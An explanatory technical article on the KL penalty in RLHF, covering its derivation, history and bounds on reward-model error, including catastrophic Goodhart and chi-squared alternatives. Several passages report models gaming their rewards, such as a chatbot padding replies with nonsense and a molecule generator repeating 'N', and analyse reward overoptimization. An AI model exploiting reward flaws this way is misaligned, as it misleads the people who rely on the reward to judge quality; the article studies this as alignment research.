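# The KL penalty in RLHF: three justifications and how the coefficient is set in practice

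## What is the KL penalty, and what does it do to a model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices and score any answer accordingly, and the language model then trains to produce answers that score highly. Most versions of the method subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model's output drifts away from that of the model it started as. This is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the drift. The coefficient β sets how large the penalty is for a given amount of drift. In *Regularization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes the penalty as the most popular restraint of its kind and as part of most RLHF implementations in 2026, though many recent recipes for training reasoning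 models and agents leave it out.

### From human comparisons to a reward

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in the response. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the policy π is the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses.

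A pretrained model has learned only to continue text, so training begins by teaching it to imitate examples of good responses written by people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Reinforcement learning then starts from the resulting supervised model, and a frozen copy of that model usually serves as the reference policy, π_ref, from which the penalty measures drift. Some projects skip the demonstrations. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) started several of its summarization runs directly from a pretrained model.

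The next step is to collect comparisons between responses. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt; a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. Researchers collect comparisons instead of absolute scores because labelers could not give consistent fine-grained scores, as Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments. Comparisons are noisy too (the InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time), so a model of them has to treat each choice as partly random.

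The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that each response has a hidden score r and that the probability of a person preferring response a to response b depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

When two responses have the same score, people are equally likely to prefer either one. When the gap is 1, people prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. This rises to 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3. Each extra unit multiplies the odds that they prefer the higher-scoring response by e, about 2.72.

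The reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built theirs by adding a layer that outputs one number to the supervised model. Training then adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that these choices determine only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged 0. Ziegler and colleagues also rescaled theirs to a variance of 1, after which a gap of 1 no longer means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred. Such rescaling affects how to interpret β, which has to be read in the units of the reward.

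The reinforcement learning usually runs on proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO samples a batch of responses from the current policy and takes several gradient steps on that batch, making tokens more probable where the reward was higher than expected and less probable where it was lower. It also clips the ratio between each token's new and old probability, which removes the incentive to move far from the policy that generated the batch. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that this clipping restrains movement away from a recent policy, not from the initial one as the KL penalty does.

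### How KL divergence measures drift

For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

with the sum running over all outcomes y. The logarithm records how many times likelier the outcome is under P than under Q, and the formula averages that log-ratio, weighting each outcome by its probability under P. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. People often speak of "KL distance", loosely, since swapping P and Q changes the value.

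The RLHF penalty uses KL(π‖π_ref), with the policy in first place. Nobody can sum over every possible response, but an average over the policy's responses is easy to estimate from samples. Lambert gives the recipe: let the policy write a response, compute the log-probability of those same tokens under the policy and under the reference, and subtract. Because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, its log-ratio is a sum over them:

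log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = Σ_t log( π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) )

where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t stands for the tokens before it. For a single response the sum can be negative, which happens whenever the policy finds the response less likely than the reference does. Only the average over the policy's responses can never fall below zero.

To see how large a nat is, suppose a policy stops giving half of the reference's responses (half by probability) and doubles the probability of the rest. Every response it now produces has a log-ratio of log 2, so the divergence is about 0.69 nats. In general, keeping only a fraction q of the reference's output in this way gives a divergence of log(1/q). A divergence of 3 nats corresponds to keeping about one part in 20, and 7 nats to about one part in 1,100.

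The order of the two distributions makes a large difference. KL(π‖π_ref) is the reverse direction, and KL(π_ref‖π), which averages over the reference's responses, is the forward one. A response with probability 0.001 under the reference and 0.5 under the policy adds 0.5 · log 500, or 3.1 nats, to the reverse divergence and almost nothing to the forward one. If the two probabilities are swapped, so are the contributions. The reverse direction therefore penalizes a policy heavily for producing responses that the reference would almost never produce, and lightly for no longer producing responses that the reference would. The policy that dropped half of the reference's responses had a reverse divergence of 0.69 nats, but its forward divergence would be infinite.

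Lambert shows that supervised training on a fixed dataset uses the forward KL divergence, since the samples come from the data. Reinforcement learning already samples from the policy, so the reverse direction is more convenient. From here on, "KL divergence" means the reverse divergence from the reference policy unless stated otherwise.

### The penalized objective and its exact optimum

Reinforcement learning with the penalty looks for the policy that maximizes

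E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where the expectation E runs over the training prompts and over the responses that the policy gives to them. The coefficient β works as an exchange rate between nats and reward. At β = 0.1, a change of policy that costs 10 nats has to raise the average reward by more than 1 to be worth making.

Since the KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses, the penalty can move inside the expectation and become part of the reward. Each response then earns

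R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

and the training algorithm maximizes the average of R. Ziegler and colleagues used this form in 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues kept it. Because the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, an implementation can hand it out piece by piece. In InstructGPT the policy receives a small charge or credit at every token, according to whether it found that token likelier or less likely than the reference did, while the reward model's score arrives only once, for the finished response.

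Unlike an ordinary reward, R depends on the policy, so it changes as the policy changes. This adds a term to the gradient, −β times the average of the gradient of log π, but that average is exactly zero because probabilities sum to 1. An algorithm can therefore treat R as a fixed number attached to each sampled response.

Some theoretical work states the same problem with a limit on the KL divergence instead of a penalty. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) maximizes the average reward while keeping the KL divergence at or below a chosen total K. The two forms lead to the same family of policies, because for every K small enough to constrain the solution, there is a β whose optimal policy has a KL divergence of exactly K.

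What policy would perfect training find? The problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Fix one prompt and leave x out of the notation. The objective is

Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization, of

Σ π(y) · [ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − r(y)/β ]

Now r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), so the two terms in the bracket merge into one logarithm:

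Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) )

This has the shape of a KL divergence, except that the quantities in the denominator do not add up to 1 and so do not form a probability distribution. Let Z be their sum, Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), and divide each of them by it:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

With that substitution, the expression to minimize becomes KL(π‖π_opt) − log Z. Training cannot affect log Z, because it does not depend on π. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_opt, so π_opt is the unique optimum and the maximum value of the original objective is β · log Z.

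Ziegler and colleagues used this formula in 2019, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) later made it the basis of a training method that needs no separate reward model. Lambert's *Lecture 10* calls π_opt the reward-tilted reference. It is the reference policy with the probability of each response multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

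For any two responses a and b, the optimum multiplies the reference's odds between them by exp((r(a) − r(b))/β). A response with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability, however high its reward. Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, because Z absorbs it, so the reward model's arbitrary zero point doesn't matter. Doubling both the rewards and β also changes nothing, because they enter the formula only as the ratio r/β. A very large β keeps the optimum close to the reference, and as β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring response.

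Training only approximates the reward-tilted reference, because computing Z would require summing over every possible response. Ziegler and colleagues measured how close training comes, using a small model and a known reward, the output of a classifier that recognizes positive reviews. They estimated the optimum by drawing many continuations from the reference and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After training on 2 million continuations, the length of their main runs, the policy still earned clearly less reward than the optimum at the same KL divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap.

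The derivation holds for any reward and any reference policy. It does not assume that the reward is accurate, that training proceeds in small steps, or that the reference policy expresses a belief. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets π_opt as a Bayesian posterior, but that interpretation needs a separate argument, and the formula holds whether or not one accepts it.

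### A three-response example

We can most easily see how the optimum behaves when the reward model is wrong somewhere by comparing two numerical measures of quality. The proxy reward is the score from the learned reward model, which training maximizes. The gold reward stands for true quality. Human judgment would be the natural gold reward, but it is expensive to collect in bulk, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labeled comparisons with it, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, and tracked both scores during optimization. Aouad and colleagues repeated this setup in 2026 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters.

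Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A is adequate, B is better, and C is bad but overrated by the reward model, for instance a confident answer full of invented detail. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.700, 0.299 and 0.001. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 4, and their gold rewards are 0, 1 and −2, so the proxy is right about A and B but badly wrong about C. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the proxy predicts that people would choose C over B 95% of the time, but they would actually do so 5% of the time. Because the reference policy almost never produces C, C barely lowers its average gold reward, which is 0.299 − 2 × 0.001 = 0.297.

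At β = 1, the tilt multiplies the three reference probabilities by exp(0) = 1, exp(1) = 2.718 and exp(4) = 54.60. This gives 0.700, 0.813 and 0.055, which sum to Z = 1.567. Dividing by Z gives probabilities of 0.447, 0.519 and 0.035. The average gold reward is then 0.519 − 2 × 0.035 = 0.449. At the optimum, the KL divergence equals the average proxy reward divided by β, minus log Z, which here is 0.658 − 0.449 = 0.21 nats. The same steps give the results for other values of β.

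| Policy | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.700 | 0.299 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.303 | 0.297 |
| Optimum at β = 2 | 0.583 | 0.411 | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.435 | 0.398 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.447 | 0.519 | 0.035 | 0.21 | 0.658 | 0.449 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.375 | 0.506 | 3.03 | 2.399 | −0.637 |

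Both averages rise from the reference to β = 2, and again to β = 1, because most of the probability that leaves A goes to B, where the proxy is right. At β = 0.5, the proxy average has more than tripled, but the gold average has fallen far below the untrained reference's because C accounts for half of all responses.

The change is abrupt because the tilt is exponential. The factor on C is exp(4/β), so halving β squares it. It rises from 7.4 at β = 2 to 55 at β = 1 and 2,981 at β = 0.5. A reference probability of one in a thousand keeps C rare at the first two values of β but not at the third.

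This is overoptimization, in which further training raises the proxy reward while the gold reward falls. In the example, the gold average peaks at about 0.451, near β = 1.07 and a KL divergence of 0.17 nats, so the β = 1 row is slightly past the best point. Below about β = 0.71, the trained policy is worse than the reference. The proxy average can exceed the gold average without overoptimization. At β = 2, the proxy average is 0.435 and the gold average is 0.398, but a little more optimization would still improve the responses.

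The modified reward R shows how the penalty limits C's probability. At the β = 2 optimum, C is about six times as likely as under the reference, so its log-ratio is 1.82 and its penalty is twice that, 3.63. Subtracting the penalty from C's proxy reward of 4 leaves R = 0.37. Response A is less likely than under the reference, so its penalty is negative and raises its reward from a proxy value of 0 to R = 0.37. R is also 0.37 for B. Since all three responses have the same modified reward, shifting probability among them gains nothing.

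With no penalty, the optimal policy would produce C every time, at a KL divergence of 6.9 nats and a gold reward of −2. Korbak and colleagues stress that an unpenalized policy would collapse onto the highest-scoring response, or a handful of them if several tied, even if the reward were perfectly accurate. They argue that a language model should keep some variety in that case too.

The example is built to make the penalty look useful. If C's gold reward were 4, matching its proxy reward, the β = 0.5 policy would have an average gold reward of 2.399, and every larger β would lower that average. The formula for the optimum would be the same in both cases, so whether the penalty helps and how large β should be depend on facts that the mathematics does not determine and on what one wants the penalty to do.

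There is no settled explanation for why RLHF uses a KL penalty. Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the motivation for it was "not widely understood", and there are three competing justifications. The most familiar is that the penalty keeps the policy's outputs in the region where the reward model can be trusted. Another is that it works as a trust region, limiting how far the policy moves in an update, and so keeps training stable. The Bayesian justification treats the reference policy as a prior and the reward as evidence, so that training with the penalty approximates the posterior. All three can justify the same objective, but they do not obviously imply the same value for the coefficient β, or even a value above zero, and it is not yet clear which of them, if any, practice follows.

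## What reasons did the researchers who introduced it give?

The KL penalty is older than RLHF for language models. It came from work on generating music, which used no reward model trained on human preferences. Its first purpose was to stop a network from losing what it had learned from data. The researchers also introduced it because they distrusted the reward.

### Melodies and molecules

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) started with a recurrent neural network that had learned to write melodies by predicting the next note in 30,000 songs. Its melodies wandered, and 63% of its notes belonged to passages that repeated one note excessively. To correct this, the researchers wrote a reward by hand, based on textbook rules of composition (stay in key, begin on the tonic, avoid too much repetition), and trained the network to maximize it.

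They did not think the rules captured good music. They called them an incomplete measure of success, and argued more generally that designers often cannot fully trust hand-written rewards. They didn't trust the data alone either, since data can carry biases and had not taught the network to structure a melody. The penalty let them use both. A frozen copy of the pretrained network supplied the probability of each note, and training maximized

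E[r]/c − KL(π‖π_ref)

Multiplying this by c gives the objective used in RLHF, with β = c. The researchers chose c = 0.5 because they thought the melodies sounded better than with larger values, which kept them closer to the training data.

They wanted variety as well, and the penalty encourages it. The KL divergence splits into two parts:

−KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log π_ref(y)] + H(π)

Here H(π) = −E[log π(y)] is the entropy of the policy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability across outputs. The first part rewards outputs that are likely under the reference policy, and the entropy rewards variety.

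These parts have very different effects when the reward is wrong. In the three-response example above, the reward model overrates the bad response C. With the full penalty at β = 1, the optimal policy produces C 3.5% of the time. With only the entropy part, it would produce C 94% of the time, because nothing would penalize C for being rare under the reference.

Jaques and colleagues trained one version of their network without the entropy part of the penalty. Listeners rated its melodies about as highly as those from the better of two versions with the full penalty, and rated all three versions above the pretrained network. This is weak evidence that the entropy part didn't matter, because the researchers sampled notes at random from every version, which restored some variety. The 192 ratings also don't show how much the whole penalty contributed, because listeners heard no melodies from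 a network trained on the rules alone.

The researchers measured what happened to such a network. The notes it chose ended up with an average log-probability of −3.65 under the pretrained network, or a probability of about one in 38. There were 38 possible actions at each step, so by this measure its choices were no more typical of real songs than random ones. The penalized versions stayed above that level through 3 million training steps.

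A second experiment, on molecules, showed a limit of the penalty. The network generated drug-like molecules as strings of characters, and the researchers added terms to the reward after noticing that the network could exploit it by repeating "N" or writing long chains of carbon atoms. Even with these terms and the penalty, the trained network tended to generate simple, carbon-heavy molecules, and its average score on one measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417, although the reward included that measure. Jaques and colleagues attribute this partly to the pretrained network, which already assigned carbon a very high probability. Because the penalty discourages departures from the reference policy, it does little to prevent exploits that are already likely under that policy.

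*Sequence Tutor* also distinguishes this penalty from a trust region. Its algorithms come from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes reward but is penalized for diverging from a "prior policy". In the original form of one of those algorithms, the prior policy is the policy from the previous iteration. The penalty then discourages large updates, but the algorithm still solves the original, unpenalized problem. Jaques and colleagues liken this to trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a 2015 forerunner of PPO that limits the size of each update. Their own prior policy stays fixed because they wanted the network to retain what it had learned from the songs.

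### Dialogue

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied the penalty to chatbots and gave another reason for using it. They wanted to train new chatbots using only a record of 14,232 exchanges between people and earlier chatbots, with no live conversations until training was over.

Their algorithm, Q-learning, estimates the total future reward that would follow each possible next word and learns to favor the word with the highest estimate. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, most choices rarely occur in the data, so their estimates are noisy, and the highest estimate is often too high by chance. Because the chatbot learns from a fixed dataset, it can't discover the error by trying the word out on a person, and training pushes it toward the replies least represented in the data. The penalty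 counters this by favoring replies that are realistic and likely to appear in the data.

This closely resembles the later argument about reward models. In both cases, a learned estimate becomes unreliable away from its training data, and maximizing that estimate favors outputs it rates too highly. But here the model was estimating future reward. The rewards themselves were mostly simple signals from the conversation, such as the user's sentiment, the number of words the user typed, and laughter, which the researchers measured by counting "ha"s. The chatbot also earned a reward for asking questions.

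Without the penalty, a chatbot learned to ask a question at every turn and to make every reply the maximum 30 tokens long, often by adding nonsense. Chatbots trained with the penalty wrote more plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful. People who chatted with either kind scored it on five qualities, for a possible total of 35. Chatbots trained with the penalty averaged between 14.0 and 14.7, and those trained without it averaged between 10.6 and 11.9.

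Compared with the pretrained model, which had no reinforcement learning, the penalized chatbots drew more of the rewarded reactions from users but got no better quality ratings. Jaques and colleagues blame the rewards, which covered only part of what makes a conversation good. The penalty seems to have prevented most of the harm from a poor reward, but not to have made the reward a useful guide to quality.

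They also credit the penalty with avoiding "instability", by which they mean instability caused by overestimated rewards. The word could suggest an early version of the trust-region justification, but they mention TRPO only as a related method that keeps a policy close to its own earlier versions.

### The first RLHF papers

Later in 2019, Ziegler and colleagues adopted the penalty, citing both of these papers, and combined it with a reward model trained on human comparisons. They gave three purposes for it: it acts as an entropy bonus, it keeps the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid, and in some of their experiments it is part of the task definition.

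In these experiments, labelers read an excerpt from a book and chose the continuation that was most "positive and happy" or most "vividly descriptive". The researchers asked them to judge style and relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Researchers can need the penalty to keep text coherent even when the reward model makes no mistakes. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment with the review classifier, the reward was correct by definition because the classifier's score was what they were trying to maximize. They still expected incoherent text without the penalty. A better reward model would not have helped, since the reward left out coherence, which they also wanted.

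The validity purpose applies when the reward model was trained on the starting model's samples, because it then has to score unfamiliar text once the policy has moved away. In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues also addressed this problem by continuing to collect comparisons of the current policy's outputs and retraining the reward model 19 times. They found this important for summarization but not for the simpler style tasks, though they caution that noise might account for much of the measured gain. Unlike the penalty, which keeps the policy near the text the reward model was trained on, fresh comparisons extend the range of text on which the reward model is reliable.

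Stiennon and colleagues named only two purposes in 2020. They explained the entropy bonus more fully, saying that it encourages the policy to explore and deters it from collapsing onto a single kind of output. The other purpose was to keep the policy from learning to produce outputs too different from those the reward model was trained on. They did not mention the definition of the task, probably because their labelers compared summaries for overall quality and not for style alone.

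"Ensure" is too strong. The penalty lowers the reward for unfamiliar outputs, but a high enough score can still outweigh it, as it does for response C at β = 0.5. The supervised model is also not quite the right reference point, because the reward model was trained on summaries from several sources, including later policies and the people who wrote the original posts. A summary could therefore be unlikely under the supervised model but similar to ones the reward model was trained on.

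In the 2022 InstructGPT paper, OpenAI's researchers gave only one reason where they introduced the penalty, to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model. Earlier researchers had always given this reason alongside others. The InstructGPT researchers no longer mentioned the entropy bonus there, and they used a separate term in the objective for the original aim of retaining what the model had learned. Reinforcement learning had made the model worse on some public language benchmarks even with the penalty, so they mixed in pretraining updates with their own coefficient.

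### Later interpretations

None of the three RLHF projects listed a trust region or Bayesian inference among the penalty's purposes. Korbak and colleagues made the Bayesian case in 2022. They knew the penalty's history and mention its earlier names, "conservative fine-tuning" and "KL-control", but they derived it from first principles. The RLHF papers had stated their reasons in a sentence or two, without showing why those reasons called for this particular penalty.

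Some of the Bayesian vocabulary predates Korbak and colleagues. The music and dialogue papers both call the pretrained network a prior, and one of the algorithms they build on comes from a 2012 paper about control by approximate inference. But in those papers the prior is a policy to stay close to while maximizing reward, whereas Korbak and colleagues treat it as something to update on evidence.

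The trust-region interpretation is harder to date. Jaques and colleagues discussed TRPO in 2016, but mainly to distinguish it from their own approach. By 2026 the interpretation had appeared in reference works. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) describes the KL term as a trust-region penalty and the reference policy as both a language prior and a trust region. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) instead justifies the penalty on the grounds that the policy may exploit errors in the reward model.

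A student would draw different conclusions from these two books about when to drop the penalty. If it is there to keep updates small, one could drop it once another mechanism does that, but if it guards against errors in the reward model, one could drop it only when the reward leaves little to exploit.

Other recent texts combine the reasons or separate them. Liu and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that the penalty discourages the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model and helps stabilize learning when that model is noisy or misspecified. They separately credit PPO's clipping with limiting the size of each update. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) describes the reference penalty as a way to preserve prior knowledge and mitigate reward hacking, in which the policy exploits flaws in the reward to raise its score. It attributes stable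 updates to PPO's clipping or to a second KL penalty, which has its own coefficient and measures distance from the recent policy.

Part of the disagreement is about terminology, because "trust region" has two meanings in this literature. In TRPO, the region moves with the policy, so it limits each step but not the total distance traveled. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the region is fixed around the reference policy, and the policy is kept inside it because the proxy reward may be wrong, which is the validity justification under another name. The same paper describes the penalty as a "last-resort hedge". Limiting how far the policy can move limits the damage from a faulty reward, but the policy still maximizes that reward within those limits.

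## Can a small KL divergence keep the reward model reliable?

The most familiar justification for the penalty concerns distribution shift. Researchers know the reward model's errors only on responses similar to its training data, and the penalty is supposed to keep the policy near such responses. This works only if a small KL divergence limits how much the reward model's average error can grow, and if being close to the reference policy also means being close to the reward model's training data.

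### How much error a given KL divergence allows

For a single prompt, the proxy reward of each response is its gold reward plus an error, r(y) = g(y) + ε(y). The zero point of the reward is arbitrary, so we can set the average error under the reference policy to zero. The justification then holds only if the average error under the trained policy, E_π[ε], stays small.

The derivation of the reward-tilted reference already supplies a way to bound it. No policy can raise E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) above β · log Z, whatever the reward is. Putting the error in place of the reward, and any positive number c in place of β, gives

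E_π[ε] ≤ c · KL(π‖π_ref) + c · log E_ref[exp(ε/c)]

where E_ref averages over the reference policy's responses. This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. To get a number out of it, we have to assume something about how common large errors are under the reference. The usual assumption is that the error is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, which roughly means that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Formally, log E_ref[exp(ε/c)] is at most σ²/(2c²) for every c. The right-hand side becomes c · KL + σ²/(2c), which is smallest at c = σ/√(2 · KL), and so

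E_π[ε] ≤ σ · √(2 · KL(π‖π_ref))

The average error cannot exceed σ at a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, 2σ at 2 nats, or about 4.5σ at 10 nats. If the errors are normally distributed, some policy reaches the limit exactly, so the assumption supports no tighter bound.

This guarantee holds, but the same inequality also limits the proxy reward. If the proxy is sub-Gaussian with scale s, its average can rise by at most s · √(2 · KL). The largest possible gain and the largest possible error therefore both grow in proportion to √KL. In the table, s = 1 and the policy is assumed to achieve the largest possible gain in proxy reward. Subtracting the largest possible error from that gain gives the guaranteed minimum change in gold reward.

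| KL divergence (nats) | Gain in proxy reward | Largest error if σ = 0.6 | Guaranteed change in gold reward | Largest error if σ = 1.2 | Guaranteed change in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | +0.4 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.2 | +0.8 | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| 8 | 4 | 2.4 | +1.6 | 4.8 | −0.8 |

Whether the bound guarantees an improvement depends on σ, not on the size of the KL divergence. It guarantees one at every KL divergence when σ = 0.6 and at none when σ = 1.2. Keeping the KL divergence small limits the harm, but it limits the benefit in the same proportion.

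When β is large, the optimal policy stays near the reference, and its average gold reward differs from the reference's by approximately Cov_ref(g, r)/β. This is positive whenever the reference's higher-scoring responses tend to be better, so a small enough move toward such a proxy raises the gold reward. The KL divergence doesn't show how small the move must be. If gold reward and error are jointly normal, the formula is exact for every β, so with a positive covariance the gold reward keeps rising however far the policy moves. Overoptimization occurs only if the relation between proxy and gold reward changes among responses that the reference rarely gives, as it does for response C in the three-response example.

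### Rare responses with extreme rewards

The scale σ is hard to know, because it depends on errors too rare to appear in a sample. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain response with probability 10⁻¹², and a flaw in the reward model gives that response a reward of 10⁶, while all other rewards are near zero. A policy that moves 1% of its probability onto this response has a KL divergence of

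0.01 · log(0.01/10⁻¹²) + 0.99 · log 0.99 ≈ 0.22 nats

and its average proxy reward rises by 10,000. At β = 0.1 the penalty for this is 0.022. To hold the optimal policy below 1% on that response, β would have to exceed about 43,000, and at that value ordinary differences in reward would have almost no influence on training.

The bound still holds here, but the smallest valid σ is about 135,000, even though the response adds only 1 to the variance of the reward under the reference policy (10⁻¹² × (10⁶)² = 1). A researcher who sampled a million responses from that policy would have a one-in-a-million chance of seeing the flaw.

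*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this failure for heavy-tailed rewards, whose probability of exceeding a threshold t falls more slowly than any exponential exp(−at). If rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward whose KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

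The proof constructs a policy that raises the probability of rewards above t to c/t, for some constant c, and leaves the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. The average reward rises by roughly c or more, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is about (c/t) · log(c/(t · p)), where p is the reference probability of exceeding t. If p falls as t⁻³, this policy gains 100 with a divergence of 0.22 nats when t is 10,000 and only 0.003 nats when t is a million. If the rewards instead follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, which has a light tail, any policy that gains 100 must have a divergence of at least about 95 nats.

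The result carries over to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, so a policy can produce any distribution over responses. If the reward model's error is heavy-tailed and the gold reward is not, some policies with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy have a very high proxy reward but a gold reward no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Here Z is infinite for every β, so the penalized objective has no maximum and a larger coefficient doesn't help.

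Training would not necessarily find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues expect that with a fixed β, reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow, which could still raise the gold reward. They worry more about training that caps the KL divergence or steers it toward a target. Under a cap, a policy can raise its proxy reward by making rare exploits more extreme, and it can leave more of the allowed KL divergence for those exploits by giving up quality elsewhere. Bounding the reward prevents this failure, but clipping can introduce other errors when the real stakes are heavy-tailed, as with trading profits. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, they prove that the failure also occurs with a method that doesn't use KL divergence and instead keeps only the responses whose proxy reward exceeds a rising threshold.

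The defenders' best reply comes from the same paper, which found that two open reward models were very unlike the example with a reward of 10⁶. Kwa and colleagues measured Starling 7B and a reward model based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 replies by the chat model Llama 7B looked roughly normally distributed, as did the Pythia-based model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify. Since sampling seldom reaches the extremes, they also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method designed to find adversarial inputs. A policy that gave the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. With the same KL divergence, a policy could keep only the highest-scoring of every 630,000 or so responses from the reference.

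The evidence comes from only two reward models of modest size, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible text. It also concerns the tails of the reward rather than those of the error, although a light-tailed reward with a heavy-tailed error would be unusual. The failure probably doesn't occur in ordinary RLHF today, but a new source of reward would need its own check.

If the reward model's error has light tails, however, the penalty may be unnecessary. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each response by exp((g + ε)/β), which is exp(g/β) · exp(ε/β). If the error is independent of the gold reward under the reference policy, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of gold rewards, which shifts as it would if the reward model were perfect. Kwa and colleagues prove that with light tails, independence and no upper limit on quality, the average gold reward grows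 without bound as β approaches zero, so weakening the penalty only helps under these conditions.

The penalty can protect quality when errors are light-tailed but depend on the gold reward, though this dependence can limit improvement. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution and the reward model makes errors only on responses within one standard deviation of average quality. These errors have a variance of 4 and average zero at every level of quality. Selecting for ever higher proxy rewards still cannot raise average quality above 1 in the limit, because almost all the highest scores go to responses of near-average quality with large errors. Kwa and colleagues suggest that some kind of dependence explains the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors instead.

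### Chi-squared penalties

Some researchers conclude that the penalty should measure a different distance. The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = E_π[ π(y)/π_ref(y) ] − 1

For the policy that puts 1% of its probability on a response that has probability 10⁻¹² under the reference model, this is about 0.01²/10⁻¹², or 10⁸, while the KL divergence is 0.22.

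The chi-squared divergence also bounds the error without assuming anything about its tails. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under the policy is at most the standard deviation of the error under the reference, multiplied by √χ². In the example, the standard deviation is about 1 and √χ² is 10,000, so the bound is about 10,000, which matches the policy's gain from exploiting the flaw.

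*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) develops this into a method for training on a fixed set of comparisons. The paper assumes bounded rewards, so its objection to the KL penalty does not depend on heavy tails. If rewards range from 0 to R, the KL-penalized optimum can make a response up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as the reference does. Adding a chi-squared penalty with the same coefficient reduces this limit to 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor. When R/β is 20, the limits are about 485 million and 21.

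Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible responses. In a version with 1,000 comparisons, the reference policy gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses have a probability of 0.0005 each, one worth 1 and the other 0, and a common worthless response has the remaining probability. There is a fair chance that neither rare response appears in the comparisons, and the reward model may then swap their values. If it does, the KL-penalized optimum at β = 0.05 gives the worthless rare response about 96% of the time. Adding the chi-squared penalty, which they define with a factor of ½, lowers that to about 0.5%, and the policy gives the safe response 99% of the time.

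A larger coefficient would also have solved this problem. At β = 0.145, the KL-penalized optimum gives the safe response 94% of the time. The example therefore shows that the KL penalty is more sensitive to β, but doesn't show that it must fail. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to argue that in some problems every β either permits overoptimization or holds the policy back too much.

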